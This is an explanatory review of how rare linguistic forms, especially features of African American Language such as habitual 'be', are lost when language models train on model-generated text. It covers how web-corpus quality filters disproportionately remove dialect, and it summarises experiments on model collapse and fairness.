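# How rare forms of language disappear when models train on model-generated text, and what quality filters do to dialect

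## What does it mean for a language model to lose the tail of its training data?

Tail loss is the decline or disappearance of rare forms of language in a language model's output. It tends to happen when developers train a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. Common words and constructions mostly survive this process, but uncommon ones become rarer and may disappear permanently. The dialects of minority groups are uncommon in most training data, and the filters that select "high-quality" text often remove dialect at a higher rate than mainstream prose. Researchers have mostly studied filtering and training on generated text separately.

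### A model as a distribution over text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model does this by assigning a probability to every possible next word. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "so long and thanks for", "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Multiplying such probabilities word by word gives the probability of any sentence or document. A computer generates text by sampling, which means drawing one word at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, recomputing the probabilities and drawing again.

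Nobody knows the true distribution of English, so developers approximate it by adjusting a model until it predicts the next word well across a finite collection of documents, called a corpus. These collections are huge (Jurafsky and Martin mention a model, Llama 3.1 405B, that Meta trained on over 15 trillion words and word-parts), but each is still only a sample of what people write. A model's output is also a sample, drawn from what the model could produce, so a rare form can go missing either when the corpus is collected or when the model generates text.

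*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes a toy language whose texts consist only of the letter a, where a text of *n* letters has probability 1/2^(*n*+1). The empty text comes up half the time, "a" a quarter of the time, and "aa" an eighth of the time. A text of ten letters has a probability of 1 in 2,048, so someone who draws a hundred texts has about a 95% chance of never seeing it. The tail of this distribution consists of the infinitely many longer texts, each of which is rare. In English, the tail includes unusual names, technical terms, regional idioms and the grammar of small dialects.

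A mode is a cluster of similar texts, such as recipes, match reports or rental contracts. A minority dialect can be a small mode of its own, since its sentences resemble one another and together make up a small share of the text. Whether a form belongs to the tail depends on the collection. A sentence that is very rare on the web may be ordinary in the homes of people who speak the dialect.

### Habitual "be"

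This literature has studied African American Language (AAL) more than any other dialect. Older work calls it African American Vernacular English, African American English or Ebonics. Many but not all African Americans speak it, as do some people who are not African American. In *What is African American Language?*, linguists at ORAAL, a public resource on AAL at the University of Oregon, describe it as a continuum in which few speakers use every feature. Audits usually compare it with White Mainstream English (WME), the variety associated with White Americans and used throughout Wikipedia. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) prefer the names AAL and WME in *Data Caricatures* because they keep the link between race and the standing of a language variety in view.

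AAL has grammatical rules, so a sentence can be ungrammatical in AAL. According to ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, speakers can say "he nice" for "he is nice" but wouldn't say "I coming over" for "I am coming over", because the verb can be dropped only where WME has "is" or "are".

Habitual "be" follows rules too. "He be driving" means that he often or usually drives, not that he is driving at the moment. Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* describes a test that Janice Jackson ran in 1998 with children of about five and six. She showed them pictures from *Sesame Street* in which Elmo was eating cookies and Cookie Monster lay ill in bed with none. When she asked "Who be eating cookies?", the children who spoke AAL pointed to Cookie Monster, and the children who spoke only standard English pointed to Elmo. When she asked who *is* eating cookies, the AAL speakers chose Elmo. A model that replaces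 "be" with "is" therefore changes what the sentence means, and a reader who does not know the form may mistake the change for a correction.

Habitual "be" is rare even in the speech of people who use it. In *Disambiguation of morpho-syntactic features of African American English*, Santiago, Martin and colleagues (2022) hand-labelled 5,133 uses of "be" in transcribed interviews with African American speakers, and 477 of them, about 9%, were habitual. The loss of the habitual form is hard to notice because it is spelled the same as every other "be". A model could produce "be" as often as people do and never use it in the habitual sense.

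Neural models seldom give any sentence a probability of exactly zero, so "losing" a form is usually a matter of degree. The form becomes less frequent than it was in human text, until no sample of practical size contains it. Average scores are a poor guide to this loss. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate a model's average error over all real text from its tail risk, the average error over rare text alone. Suppose that one text in ten thousand contains habitual "be", that a model's error starts out about the same on all texts, and that it then doubles only on those containing the form. The overall average rises by a hundredth of one percent, which hardly anyone would notice. For this reason, "tail loss" covers the loss of rare forms whether or not average performance falls.

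### Generations, and the idea of collapse

A generation is one round of training a model and collecting its output for the next model's training set. Recursive training repeats these rounds, so each new model learns wholly or partly from earlier models' output.

Suppose people's writing contains ten sentences like "he be driving" in every million. A model that learned this rate perfectly might still produce seven or thirteen in its own million sentences, and the next model would learn that rate instead. If one model's output happens to contain none, a model trained only on that output has no examples to learn from. Chance alone can cause this loss, and the limits of models and training methods add further errors.

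Developers can *replace* the old data, so that each model trains only on its predecessor's output, or *accumulate* it, keeping the old text and adding the new output. They can also add fresh human text, which is writing by people that is new to the training set in that generation. In the million-sentence example, either accumulating data or adding fresh human text would make it possible for a vanished form to return.

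Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) named the general problem in *The Curse of Recursion*, a preprint about what would happen to later versions of GPT once models had written much of the text online. They called the effect "model dementia" in the first version, but changed it to "model collapse" after readers objected that the name made light of an illness. The new name was an analogy with mode collapse, a known fault of generative adversarial networks. In those systems, one network produces outputs and another classifies them as real or fake. In mode collapse, the first network ends up repeating a handful of outputs that the second classifies as real.

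A revised version appeared in *Nature* in July 2024 as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The preprint's summary had blamed the use of model-generated content for irreversible defects, and the *Nature* summary blames its "indiscriminate use", which is a narrower claim. Both versions describe collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the training set of the next, and both distinguish an early from a late form:

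- In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution.
- In late collapse, the model converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance, that is, much less spread.

Early collapse could leave a model that writes good encyclopedia prose but almost never produces "he be driving". Late collapse would be obvious, since the output would have shrunk to a narrow range of text unlike the original. The preprint also says that late collapse "entangles different modes", a phrase the *Nature* definition omits. For a dialect, entanglement might mean that the model scatters "be" at random through otherwise mainstream sentences, without following the dialect's grammar.

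In the discussion section of their *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues write that low-probability events "are often relevant to marginalized groups", which they give as a reason to care about the tail. This remark is not a finding about dialect, because their language experiments used text from Wikipedia.

Other researchers have since used "model collapse" in different ways, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 publications. One counts any rise in average error as collapse, while another requires the error to grow without limit. Two research groups could therefore disagree about whether a model had collapsed if its error rose and then levelled off. A separate definition is the disappearance of real tail data, which Schaeffer and colleagues note can fall hardest on marginalized groups. They are generally sceptical about collapse, and think the most alarming forecasts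 rely on an unrealistic assumption that developers discard all earlier data after every round. But they still see "very real threats" in the tails, the part of the idea that bears on dialect.

### From the web to the training set

Developers filter web text before they train a model on it. Most start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that an automated program collects. Ten of the 12 open corpora that Deas and colleagues examined take more than three quarters of their documents from it. Developers extract the text from these pages and then run it through several kinds of filter, in an order that varies by corpus.

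Language identification estimates which language a document is in. A developer who wants an English corpus keeps the documents that score high enough for English, and unfamiliar spelling or grammar could lower a document's score.

A toxicity filter removes text that a rule or classifier marks as offensive. The simplest version is a blocklist, which drops any document containing a listed word, regardless of who wrote the word or why. A blocklist reduced C4, a widely used corpus drawn from Common Crawl, from about 395 million documents to about 365 million.

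A quality filter selects which of the remaining documents are good enough to train on, but there is no agreed definition of "good enough". Most of the work that Deas and colleagues reviewed counts data as high-quality if models trained on it do well on broad benchmarks, with questions from sources such as academic exams and video captions. Other developers treat a source like Wikipedia as the standard for good text and build filters around it. A smaller number look for properties of the text itself, such as educational value. None of these standards is explicitly about dialect, but each favours some kinds of writing, and Wikipedia is written largely in White Mainstream English (WME). Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep WME than African American Language (AAL).

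A filter's effect on a minority group also depends on whether the text is about the group or written by its members, so "minority text" is too loose a term. A grammar article that explains habitual "be" in mainstream prose is about AAL. A forum post in AAL on how to change a brake pad is by an AAL speaker but about cars. A Black journalist may write about city politics in WME, in which case neither the grammar nor the topic marks the author's identity. A blocklist that contains a group's name would tend to catch writing about that group, in any variety. A classifier that rewards resemblance to Wikipedia is more likely to catch the forum post.

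Deas and colleagues found that some of the C4 documents an automatic classifier had labelled as African American Language (AAL) were imitations, such as posts from corporate social media accounts. Others were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, with no AAL grammar. The label also covered hip hop lyrics, which belong to Black culture but do not necessarily reflect how people talk. The number of documents labelled AAL in a corpus could therefore stay the same from year to year while the amount of everyday language from AAL speakers shrank.

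### Where filtering and recursion meet

Developers who scrape model-generated text from the web can run it through the same kinds of filter as human text. Suppose a filter keeps half of all documents but only a quarter of those in AAL. Its relative retention of AAL, *k*, is the fraction of AAL documents it keeps divided by the fraction of all documents it keeps. Here *k* is 0.5, so AAL's share of the corpus halves in a single pass. Over several generations the losses may compound, because the filter acts again on the output of a model that already learned from too little AAL. But fresh human text might make up the difference each time. A model's version of AAL might also be bland enough to pass filters that would reject the original, which would keep up the number of documents counted as AAL even as the language itself was lost.

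Testing whether filtering speeds the disappearance of dialect across generations of models would mean following a feature such as habitual "be" through several generations, with and without the filter, and counting how often it appears. Even the counting is difficult. The best classifier that Santiago and colleagues built for telling habitual "be" from other kinds reached an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.65 out of 1.

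## Why do rare forms vanish before common ones?

Rare forms vanish first partly because a random sample is more likely to miss them. In a corpus the size of the web, random sampling changes a form's share slowly, and the changes average out to zero. Training methods and text-generation settings add errors that mostly reduce the share of rare forms, and these errors can nearly eliminate a form within a few generations of models.

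### Loss by chance

Suppose a fraction *p* of a model's documents contain some form, and a developer draws *n* documents at random to train the next model. Each document lacks the form with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them lack it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *n* is 1,000, a form with a share of 0.1% goes missing 37% of the time. A form ten times as common, with a share of 1%, goes missing about 4 times in 100,000.

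If the next model estimates probabilities by counting, it gives a missing form a probability of zero. The loss is permanent unless text from outside the chain of models reintroduces the form. A neural model seldom gives a probability of exactly zero, but the practical result is much the same.

A form that survives can still drift in frequency. The developer should expect about *np* copies of it, with a typical error of about √(*np*), so the relative error in the form's share is about 1/√(*np*). In 1,000 documents, a form with a share of 10% should appear 100 times, give or take 10%. At 1% it should appear ten times, give or take about 32%, and at 0.1% the typical error is as large as the share itself. While these errors remain small, they grow with the square root of the number of generations, so the typical error after four generations is twice that after one.

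If many developers ran separate chains of models, a form's average share across the chains would stay at *p*, because gains in some chains would offset losses in others. Biologists find the same pattern in genetic drift, the random rise and fall of gene variants in a population. But once a form's share in a chain reaches zero, it can't return, while a common form that drifts from 50% to 45% can still drift back.

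Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, modelled the choice of the next word after a fixed context, with each generation trained only on *n* samples from the one before. In this setting, a single word is certain to end up with all the probability, an extreme version of late collapse that they call "total collapse". Each word's chance of being the last survivor equals its original share, so a word that starts at 1% outlasts all the others in one chain of generations out of a hundred, on average.

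Their theorem also gives the rate at which diversity is lost. With *n* samples per generation, the probability that two random draws produce different words is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/*n* each generation. With 1,000 samples, it halves in about 690 generations. The expected time to total collapse is between the order of *n* and *n*² generations, and in simulations it was close to *n*. Seddik and colleagues describe training on generated text alone as a worst case that is unlikely in practice.

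In a large corpus, most words disappear long before total collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) worked out how long a word lasts in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. If a word appears λ times in the original data, its probability of surviving *k* generations is at least 1 − e^(−λ/*k*). A word that appears ten times has at least a 63% chance of lasting ten generations. For a word that appears 100 times, that chance is more than 99.99%, and its chance of lasting 100 generations is at least 63%. The time a word takes to disappear is therefore roughly proportional to its original count.

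The formula uses the number of times a form appears in the corpus rather than its share of the text. A form that appears about once per million documents is very fragile in a corpus of a million documents, but much safer in a corpus of a billion, where it appears about a thousand times. Suresh and colleagues derived the result for models that treat each word separately. They then ran a chain of n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, on Wikipedia text, generating a million words per generation. The fraction of distinct forms that survived stayed close to their bounds, even though the theory did not strictly cover these models.

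### Chance in a corpus of realistic size

Suppose a web corpus contains about 63,000 documents in AAL. The sampling error in AAL's share of the corpus is then about 1/√63,000, or 0.4% of that share, after one generation and about 4% after 100. By the bound from Suresh and colleagues, the dialect would have at least an even chance of lasting some 90,000 generations if sampling error were the only cause of loss.

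A dialect's individual features are more likely to disappear than the dialect itself. If only six of those documents contain an unusual construction, its typical sampling error is about 41% per generation, and the bound guarantees only a 45% chance that it lasts ten generations. A construction that appears in one document has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation. So a dialect could keep its share of documents while losing some of its rarest constructions.

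A larger corpus contains more examples of any given form, but it also brings in new forms that are as rare as the old ones were. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) gives a formula for this effect. Word frequencies follow a power law, in which the *i*-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α. In a sample of *m* words, the share made up of words that occur exactly once is proportional to *m*^(1/α − 1). Cao and colleagues measured α at 1.114 for a collection of short stories, so ten times as much text would reduce this share by only about 21%. For computer code, which has a thinner tail, they measured 1.5, so the same increase would cut the share by more than half.

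A language model also has to learn how often "be" follows "he" in a particular kind of sentence, and even a huge corpus may contain few sentences of that kind. Seddik and colleagues point out that when there are many contexts, each has few samples, so collapse within a single context could come fairly quickly. However, their model learns every context separately. A neural network can learn something about "she be working" from "he be driving", so it is probably less fragile than their calculation implies.

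### Errors in training

Shortage of data is one of three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identify. They call it statistical approximation error and consider it the primary source of collapse. It disappears as the sample becomes infinitely large, while the other two would remain:

- Functional expressivity error arises when a model is too simple to represent the data. Their example is an attempt to fit one bell curve to data that come from two. If one of the two groups is a small dialect, the curve will sit near the larger group and treat the dialect as stray points.
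- Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as a bias in the algorithm that adjusts the model or a poor choice of what to optimise.

Shumailov and colleagues say that each source of error can make collapse worse or better. For example, greater capacity may help a model fit the true distribution, but it may also help it fit the noise in its sample. The definitions don't imply that the errors fall mainly on rare forms, so experiments have to test whether they do.

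Such an experiment is difficult because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) got around this by creating an artificial language with known probabilities. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and used its output as the language, since they could compute the exact probability it gave to any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

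The new models gave most of the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. When LeBrun and colleagues increased the training set to 30 million sentences, the error fell at first and then levelled off above zero.

By contrast, after about five passes through the training data, a model could recover the probabilities of sentences in that data almost perfectly, whether they were rare or common. A model might therefore reproduce a well-known lyric in AAL and still underestimate the probability of a new sentence with the same grammar, although LeBrun and colleagues did not test dialect.

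LeBrun and colleagues found that the probability missing from rare sentences had not gone to common ones. They then made up to 30 random changes to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words, and found that the models gave the badly damaged sentences too much probability. The experiment therefore explains how rare sentences lose probability, but it does not show mainstream sentences taking their place. A model with this fault would replace some of its African American Language (AAL) with garbled text.

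These models were small by current standards, and they belonged to the same family as the model that defined the artificial language, which LeBrun and colleagues expected to make the task easier than learning real English. They also found larger errors when the artificial language was less varied. If generated text is less varied than human text, a model trained on it could underestimate rare sentences even more than its predecessor did, but their experiment covered only one round of training.

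*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) proposes one cause for this kind of bias. At each training step, the algorithm slightly lowers the scores of tokens (words or parts of words) that did not come next and sharply raises the score of the one that did. With the simplest algorithm, these changes balance when the model's probability for a token matches the token's frequency in the data.

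Developers mostly train models with algorithms such as Adam, which divides each change to the model's weights by a running average of the size of recent changes. When a rare token appears, this average jumps, which shrinks the upward change in the token's probability. The average then fades until the token next appears, which enlarges the downward changes. As a result, the token's probability settles below its true frequency.

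Kar derives the shortfall for a simplified relative of Adam, assuming that a token appears at regular intervals. If the running average covers about 100 steps, a token that appears every 100 steps settles at about 77% of its true frequency, compared with about 22% for one that appears every 500 steps and 3% for one that appears every 1,000. The learning rate does not affect these values. In simulations with random intervals, the rarest tokens fell even further below their true frequency than the formula predicts, though some moderately rare ones ended up slightly above theirs.

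This is a new preprint, and Kar tested the theory only on very small models. The bias also depends on how much text the algorithm processes per step. With 4,096 tokens per step and a common setting of Adam, the bias becomes substantial for tokens rarer than about 12 in a million. With four million tokens per step, which is more realistic for a large model, the same formula gives a threshold of about 12 in a billion. Distinctive dialect spellings might be that rare, but the token "be" is one of the most common in English, so this mechanism wouldn't explain the loss of its habitual use.

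Cao and colleagues found related evidence in larger models, with up to about 70 billion parameters. They used each model's probabilities to measure the unpredictability of its own output and of human text, which should match. On Wikipedia passages and stories, the models' output became less predictable as it grew longer, while human text stayed about level. On these texts, a model ten times larger had an error only about 11% smaller.

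That measures overall unpredictability, so it doesn't establish whether large models still underestimate rare sentences as GPT-2 did. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally produces a rare word it saw too few times in training, and that its later predictions are less accurate with this word in the context. The usual remedy is to suppress unlikely words during generation, which makes text more coherent but less diverse and removes legitimate rare forms along with the errors.

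### Temperature and top-p

Decoding is the process of choosing words from a model's probabilities. One common setting is temperature, written τ. The computer raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature moves probability from unlikely words to likely ones.

Suppose a model can continue a sentence in two ways, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. At a temperature of 0.7, the probability of the rarer wording falls to 0.14%. A second model that learns this probability exactly and generates text at the same temperature will use the rarer wording 0.0085% of the time. The table shows how the same temperature affects different starting probabilities.

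| Share in human text | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 15% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.0085% | 0.00015% |

All three wordings lose share, but the rarest loses 86% of its share in the first generation, while the 30% wording loses less than a quarter. The loss also speeds up, because the rarer a form becomes, the larger the fraction of its share it loses in the next generation. In a million choices, the 1% wording would appear 10,000 times in human text, then about 1,400 times, then 85 times, and then once or twice. By the third generation, there is about a 22% chance that it does not appear at all. Temperature can therefore make a form that began with thousands of uses rare enough for chance to remove it.

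Top-p sampling can remove a form immediately. It ranks the possible next words by probability, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. If one wording has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the first reaches the total by itself and the second is never chosen. A 1% word is safer where many continuations are plausible. If 100 words each had a probability of 1%, top-p would keep 90 of them. Forms that compete with a single dominant alternative are the most vulnerable, as "he be driving" may compete with "he is driving".

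Shumailov and colleagues used an even stricter decoding method, five-way beam search, to generate the text for their language-model experiment. It keeps only the five most probable partial continuations at each step. This strongly favoured probable text, in addition to the effects of finite samples, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the damage came from chance.

The further training that chat models receive can have a similar effect to lowering the temperature. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made output more predictable and models worse at predicting human text. In the largest models, the output became too predictable. Text generated by such a model at a temperature of 1 might still contain fewer rare forms than text written by people.

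### Training on a shortened tail

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies how the next model changes when its training data lack part of the tail. It starts from Zipf's law, under which the *i*-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/*i*^β. If β is 1.5, the hundredth item is a thousand times rarer than the first. Generated data could cut the tail, so that nothing beyond some rank *k* appears, or thin it, so that rare items appear less often than the law predicts.

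Top-p sampling cuts the tail deliberately. A finite sample also cuts it, since most items too rare to be expected even once will be absent. Dohmatob and colleagues show that a sample of *T* items reaches to about rank *T*^(1/β), so with β at 1.5 a million items cover roughly the 10,000 most common ones. Lower temperature thins the tail by changing the exponent from β to β/τ. (Their text describes a thinned tail as having a smaller exponent, but this formula gives a larger one when τ is below 1, as a thinner tail requires.)

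The simplest learner in the theory memorises the correct answer for every item it sees and fails on all others, so its error is the probability that a real item was absent from its training data. With human data and β at 1.5, this error is proportional to *T*^(−1/3), so a thousand times as much data reduces it tenfold. Such relations between error and the amount of data are called scaling laws.

If the training data have no items beyond rank *k*, the error is roughly *T*^(−1/3) + *k*^(−1/2), where *T* is the amount of training data. With *k* at 10,000, the second term is 0.01, and more generated text will not lower it because that text lacks the missing items. When each generation trains on a finite sample from the last, every round adds another term of this kind, so the error that more data cannot remove grows in proportion to the number of generations.

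A thinned tail slows learning but doesn't stop it, because the rare items are still present and the learner has to go through far more text to find them. At a temperature of 0.7, β rises from 1.5 to about 2.14, and a tenfold improvement requires around 19,000 times as much data, compared with 1,000 times as much when the learner trains on human data.

Dohmatob and colleagues compared this theory with trained models. In one test, a network learned to compute the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Large divisors are rare among random pairs, and the network's answers left out the rarest ones. Networks trained on those answers failed to learn some divisors that networks trained on correct data did learn.

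They also fine-tuned Llama 2, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, on passages from Wikipedia. They trained each new generation on text that the previous one produced with temperature and top-p both set to 0.9. More data helped less with every generation, as the theory predicts. The test measured average error on Wikipedia text, so it supports the changed scaling law but does not show which expressions disappeared. It also does not separate the effect of temperature from that of top-p.

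### From words to whole documents

A dialect belongs to a whole document, so the figures for single words do not apply to it directly. Suppose that habitual "be" has an overall share of 1% at some point in a sentence, and that all of this comes from the 2% of documents in AAL, where the model chooses "be" half the time. Once a document is clearly in AAL, the odds of "be" are even, and temperature does not change even odds. The feature then becomes rarer only if the model writes fewer AAL documents, whereas applying the table above to the overall share would predict a fall to 0.14%.

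Whether a model generates a document in AAL depends on the prompt and on how the document opens. If the model is continuing a passage of AAL, its context already contains evidence of the dialect, but if it starts from a neutral question, it may have to generate several unlikely words before the dialect is established, and decoding makes each of those words less likely.

Small reductions in probability can compound. Suppose a document counts as AAL only if the model makes ten separate choices, each with a 40% probability. A temperature of 0.7 lowers each probability only to about 36%, but the probability of making all ten choices falls by about two thirds. Dohmatob and colleagues note that cutting off unlikely words one at a time can similarly thin the tail of the distribution of whole sequences.

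Chance losses also depend on how a feature's uses are clustered. A thousand uses of habitual "be" are less safe in ten long documents than in a thousand separate ones, because a sample that misses one of the ten loses about a hundred uses at once. The number of documents is therefore a better guide to a dialect's safety than the number of words.

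## Do experiments show rare forms disappearing first?

Experiments with images and simple statistical models have shown rare material thinning out early. Text experiments are harder to interpret because most measured average error or overall variety, neither of which shows which forms disappeared first. None of these experiments tracked a dialect.

### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

The best-known experiment with text appears in the *Nature* paper on model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that had already learned from a large corpus. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the 64 tokens that followed each block. These continuations formed a training set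 as large as the original, and they trained the next model on it. They continued to the ninth generation and repeated the whole chain five times.

The researchers measured average error as perplexity. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely options, so lower is better. On real Wikipedia text, OPT-125M scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 afterwards. When each generation trained only on its predecessor's output, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points. The damage was minor in a second setting, where every generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data. However, models in that setting also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original data.

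Another of their measurements is more informative about rare text than this average. They used the original fine-tuned model to compute the perplexity of each passage that later generations produced. Later generations produced more passages to which the original model gave a high probability, as one would expect if rare forms were disappearing. But their output also developed a longer tail of errors, passages so improbable that the original model would never have produced them.

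One prompt was a passage about the design of English parish church towers. The model trained on real text continued it with a few sentences about Revival architecture. By the fifth generation the continuation was a list of languages, and by the ninth it was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. A test that only counted unusual sentences would find many rare forms in this output.

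The repetition in lists like these doesn't explain the collapse. When Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases during generation, perplexity doubled compared with the original, and the models still drifted towards more probable text.

The experiment is weak evidence about rare forms because nobody counted them. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which favours probable text and so would exaggerate the loss. But they used a real Wikipedia passage for every prompt, which would have kept the output closer to human writing. They also built each new generation on whichever model did best on real text, and they note that collapse could be more pronounced in practice. Wikipedia is mostly in White Mainstream English (WME), so there was little African American Language (AAL) to lose.

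Shumailov and colleagues have clearer evidence from outside language. In the paper's supplement, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them, on pictures of handwritten digits. Each later generation learned only from pictures that the previous one had generated. They then used the original network to compress the pictures from every generation and looked at how the resulting numbers were distributed. Within nine generations, the extreme values had disappeared and the pictures had bunched around the average. By the twentieth, the pictures looked like blends of all the digits, which is the entangling of modes that the 2023 preprint describes.

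They also fitted a statistical model with two clusters to 1,000 points per generation. The fit was good at first and badly wrong by generation 50, and by generation 2,000 the model had shrunk almost to a single point. These experiments observe the tail directly, but neither used language, and neither labelled a minority and followed its share.

### Scores for diversity

Some experiments have measured the variety of generated text instead of its error. According to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), Guo, Shang and colleagues found in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2024) that training on generated text reduces the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings from one generation to the next.

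Diversity scores bear more directly on the question than perplexity does, since a language that loses its rare forms also loses variety. But a diversity score describes a body of text as a whole, so it doesn't show which forms were lost. Lexical diversity would fall whether a model stopped using the vocabulary of AAL or used fewer chemical names. A fall in diversity is therefore consistent with rare forms disappearing first, but doesn't establish that they did.

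Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their models repeatedly, but developers usually train a new generation of large models from scratch. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) studied that case in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, using an artificial language of logic expressions such as "not (True and False)". All 10,000 expressions in the starting set were true, so a computer could check whether a generated expression was well formed and correct. They trained a GPT-style model with 10.6 million parameters on these expressions and used it to generate 10,000 more at a temperature of 0.8. They then trained a new model from scratch on the next training set, and continued this way for 50 generations.

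To measure diversity, Briesch and colleagues compared every pair of expressions in a sample. They counted the edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one, and averaged the results. When each generation's output completely replaced the old data, this score fell steeply, and by generation 39 the model was producing a single expression over and over. When new output made up only a tenth of each training set and the rest came from the previous set, diversity held steady for about ten generations but had fallen 68% by the end. It fell much more slowly when they gave every earlier generation an equal share of the training set, or when they let the set grow and added some fresh data each time.

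Sampling error alone can't explain a collapse in 39 generations. Seddik and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 samples per generation, sampling error would take on the order of 10,000 generations to leave only one surviving form. Lowered temperature and training errors probably caused most of the collapse.

The diversity score is again an average, so it does not show whether the rarest expressions disappeared first. The correctness scores are more informative here, although Briesch and colleagues did not design them for this purpose. About 20% of the first model's expressions were wrong, nearly all of them well formed but false. When model output replaced the old data, every expression was true by generation 6, even without a filter. If the choice between true and false were a single step, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 would by itself reduce a share of 20% to about 1.4% in five generations.

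The false expressions were mistakes, so losing them looked like an improvement. A model could likewise score higher on "correct" English while losing habitual "be".

### Faces

To find out whether a particular group disappears, researchers have to label the group and count it. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) did this in *Fairness Feedback Loops* with several datasets, including CelebA and FairFace, which contain photographs of faces rather than dialect text.

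They trained an image generator on the original data, then trained each later generator on images from the one before it. A classifier trained on the original data assigned each generated image to a group. In one version, they also trained a chain of classifiers, each on labels from the previous one, so that mistakes in both the labels and the images could build up.

Wyllie and colleagues trained successive models on CelebA, with both generated images and classifier labels passed from one generation to the next. Accuracy dropped by 15%, and the group they call minoritized disappeared completely. They report that chains of generators converge on the majority, that models can perform poorly within a few generations, and that groups can lose representation even when the original dataset is unbiased. They also found harm when one fixed generator supplied the images and only the labels passed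 from classifier to classifier. They simulated a remedy that rebalances the training batches.

This is the most direct evidence that recursive training can remove a minority, because the experiments measured the group's share. It is less certain that the same would happen to a dialect. Each face in the experiments has one group label, while a text can mix AAL and WME, and a model could lose the dialect one feature at a time. A classifier trained on the original photographs may also misjudge generated ones as their quality declines, which would distort the measured share.

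### Biographies of men and women

Proskurina and colleagues studied what happens to groups in text. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by gender and occupation, and selected 27,752 of them, divided equally among 28 professions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, on these biographies and then retrained it for five rounds on biographies it had generated itself, discarding the old ones each time.

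The model generated the biographies in two ways. In the seeded setting, it completed a human biography from the first 30 tokens. This human opening made up nearly half of each text on average, so the training set still contained a good deal of human writing. In the few-shot setting, the model generated a new biography after receiving three human ones as examples.

After each round, they gave the model real biographies and had it choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. They compared the model's accuracy for men and women within each profession and combined the differences into one number, the equal-opportunity gap. A gap of zero would mean the model was equally accurate for men and women in every profession. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. As a control, they retrained the model repeatedly on the human biographies alone.

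The table shows the gap in percentage points, then the MMLU score, for the version in which each round started from the previous round's model. Round 0 is the model after its first training on human biographies.

| Round | Seeded | Few-shot | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 | 12.6 / 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 | 11.3 / 38.2 |
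| 3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 | 12.4 / 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 | 12.6 / 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 | – |

In the seeded setting, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4, though not steadily, while MMLU fell from 42.1 to 32.1. After four rounds of retraining, MMLU had fallen almost as far in the control, which used human biographies (34.6), as with seeded ones (33.8), so most of that decline came from repeated training on a narrow kind of text. The gap, however, stayed between 11 and 13 points with human text and reached 20 with generated text.

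In the few-shot setting, the gap peaked in the second round and ended close to where it began. This was hardly a recovery, because a gap can also close when the model is failing both groups. By then, the model's MMLU score was about what random guessing would give, and it had become worse at recognising professions.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The best evidence is from another version of the experiment, in which they went back to an earlier model each round and trained it on the newest biographies. After one round of seeded training, the gap had risen from 13.2 to 17.5 and MMLU had not fallen. They also point out that perplexity improved as the gap grew, falling from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded setting of the table. However, they computed perplexity on each round's own training data, so the improvement mainly indicates that the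 training text had become easier to predict. Perplexity also fell in the control, to 12.0, as the model trained repeatedly on the same human text.

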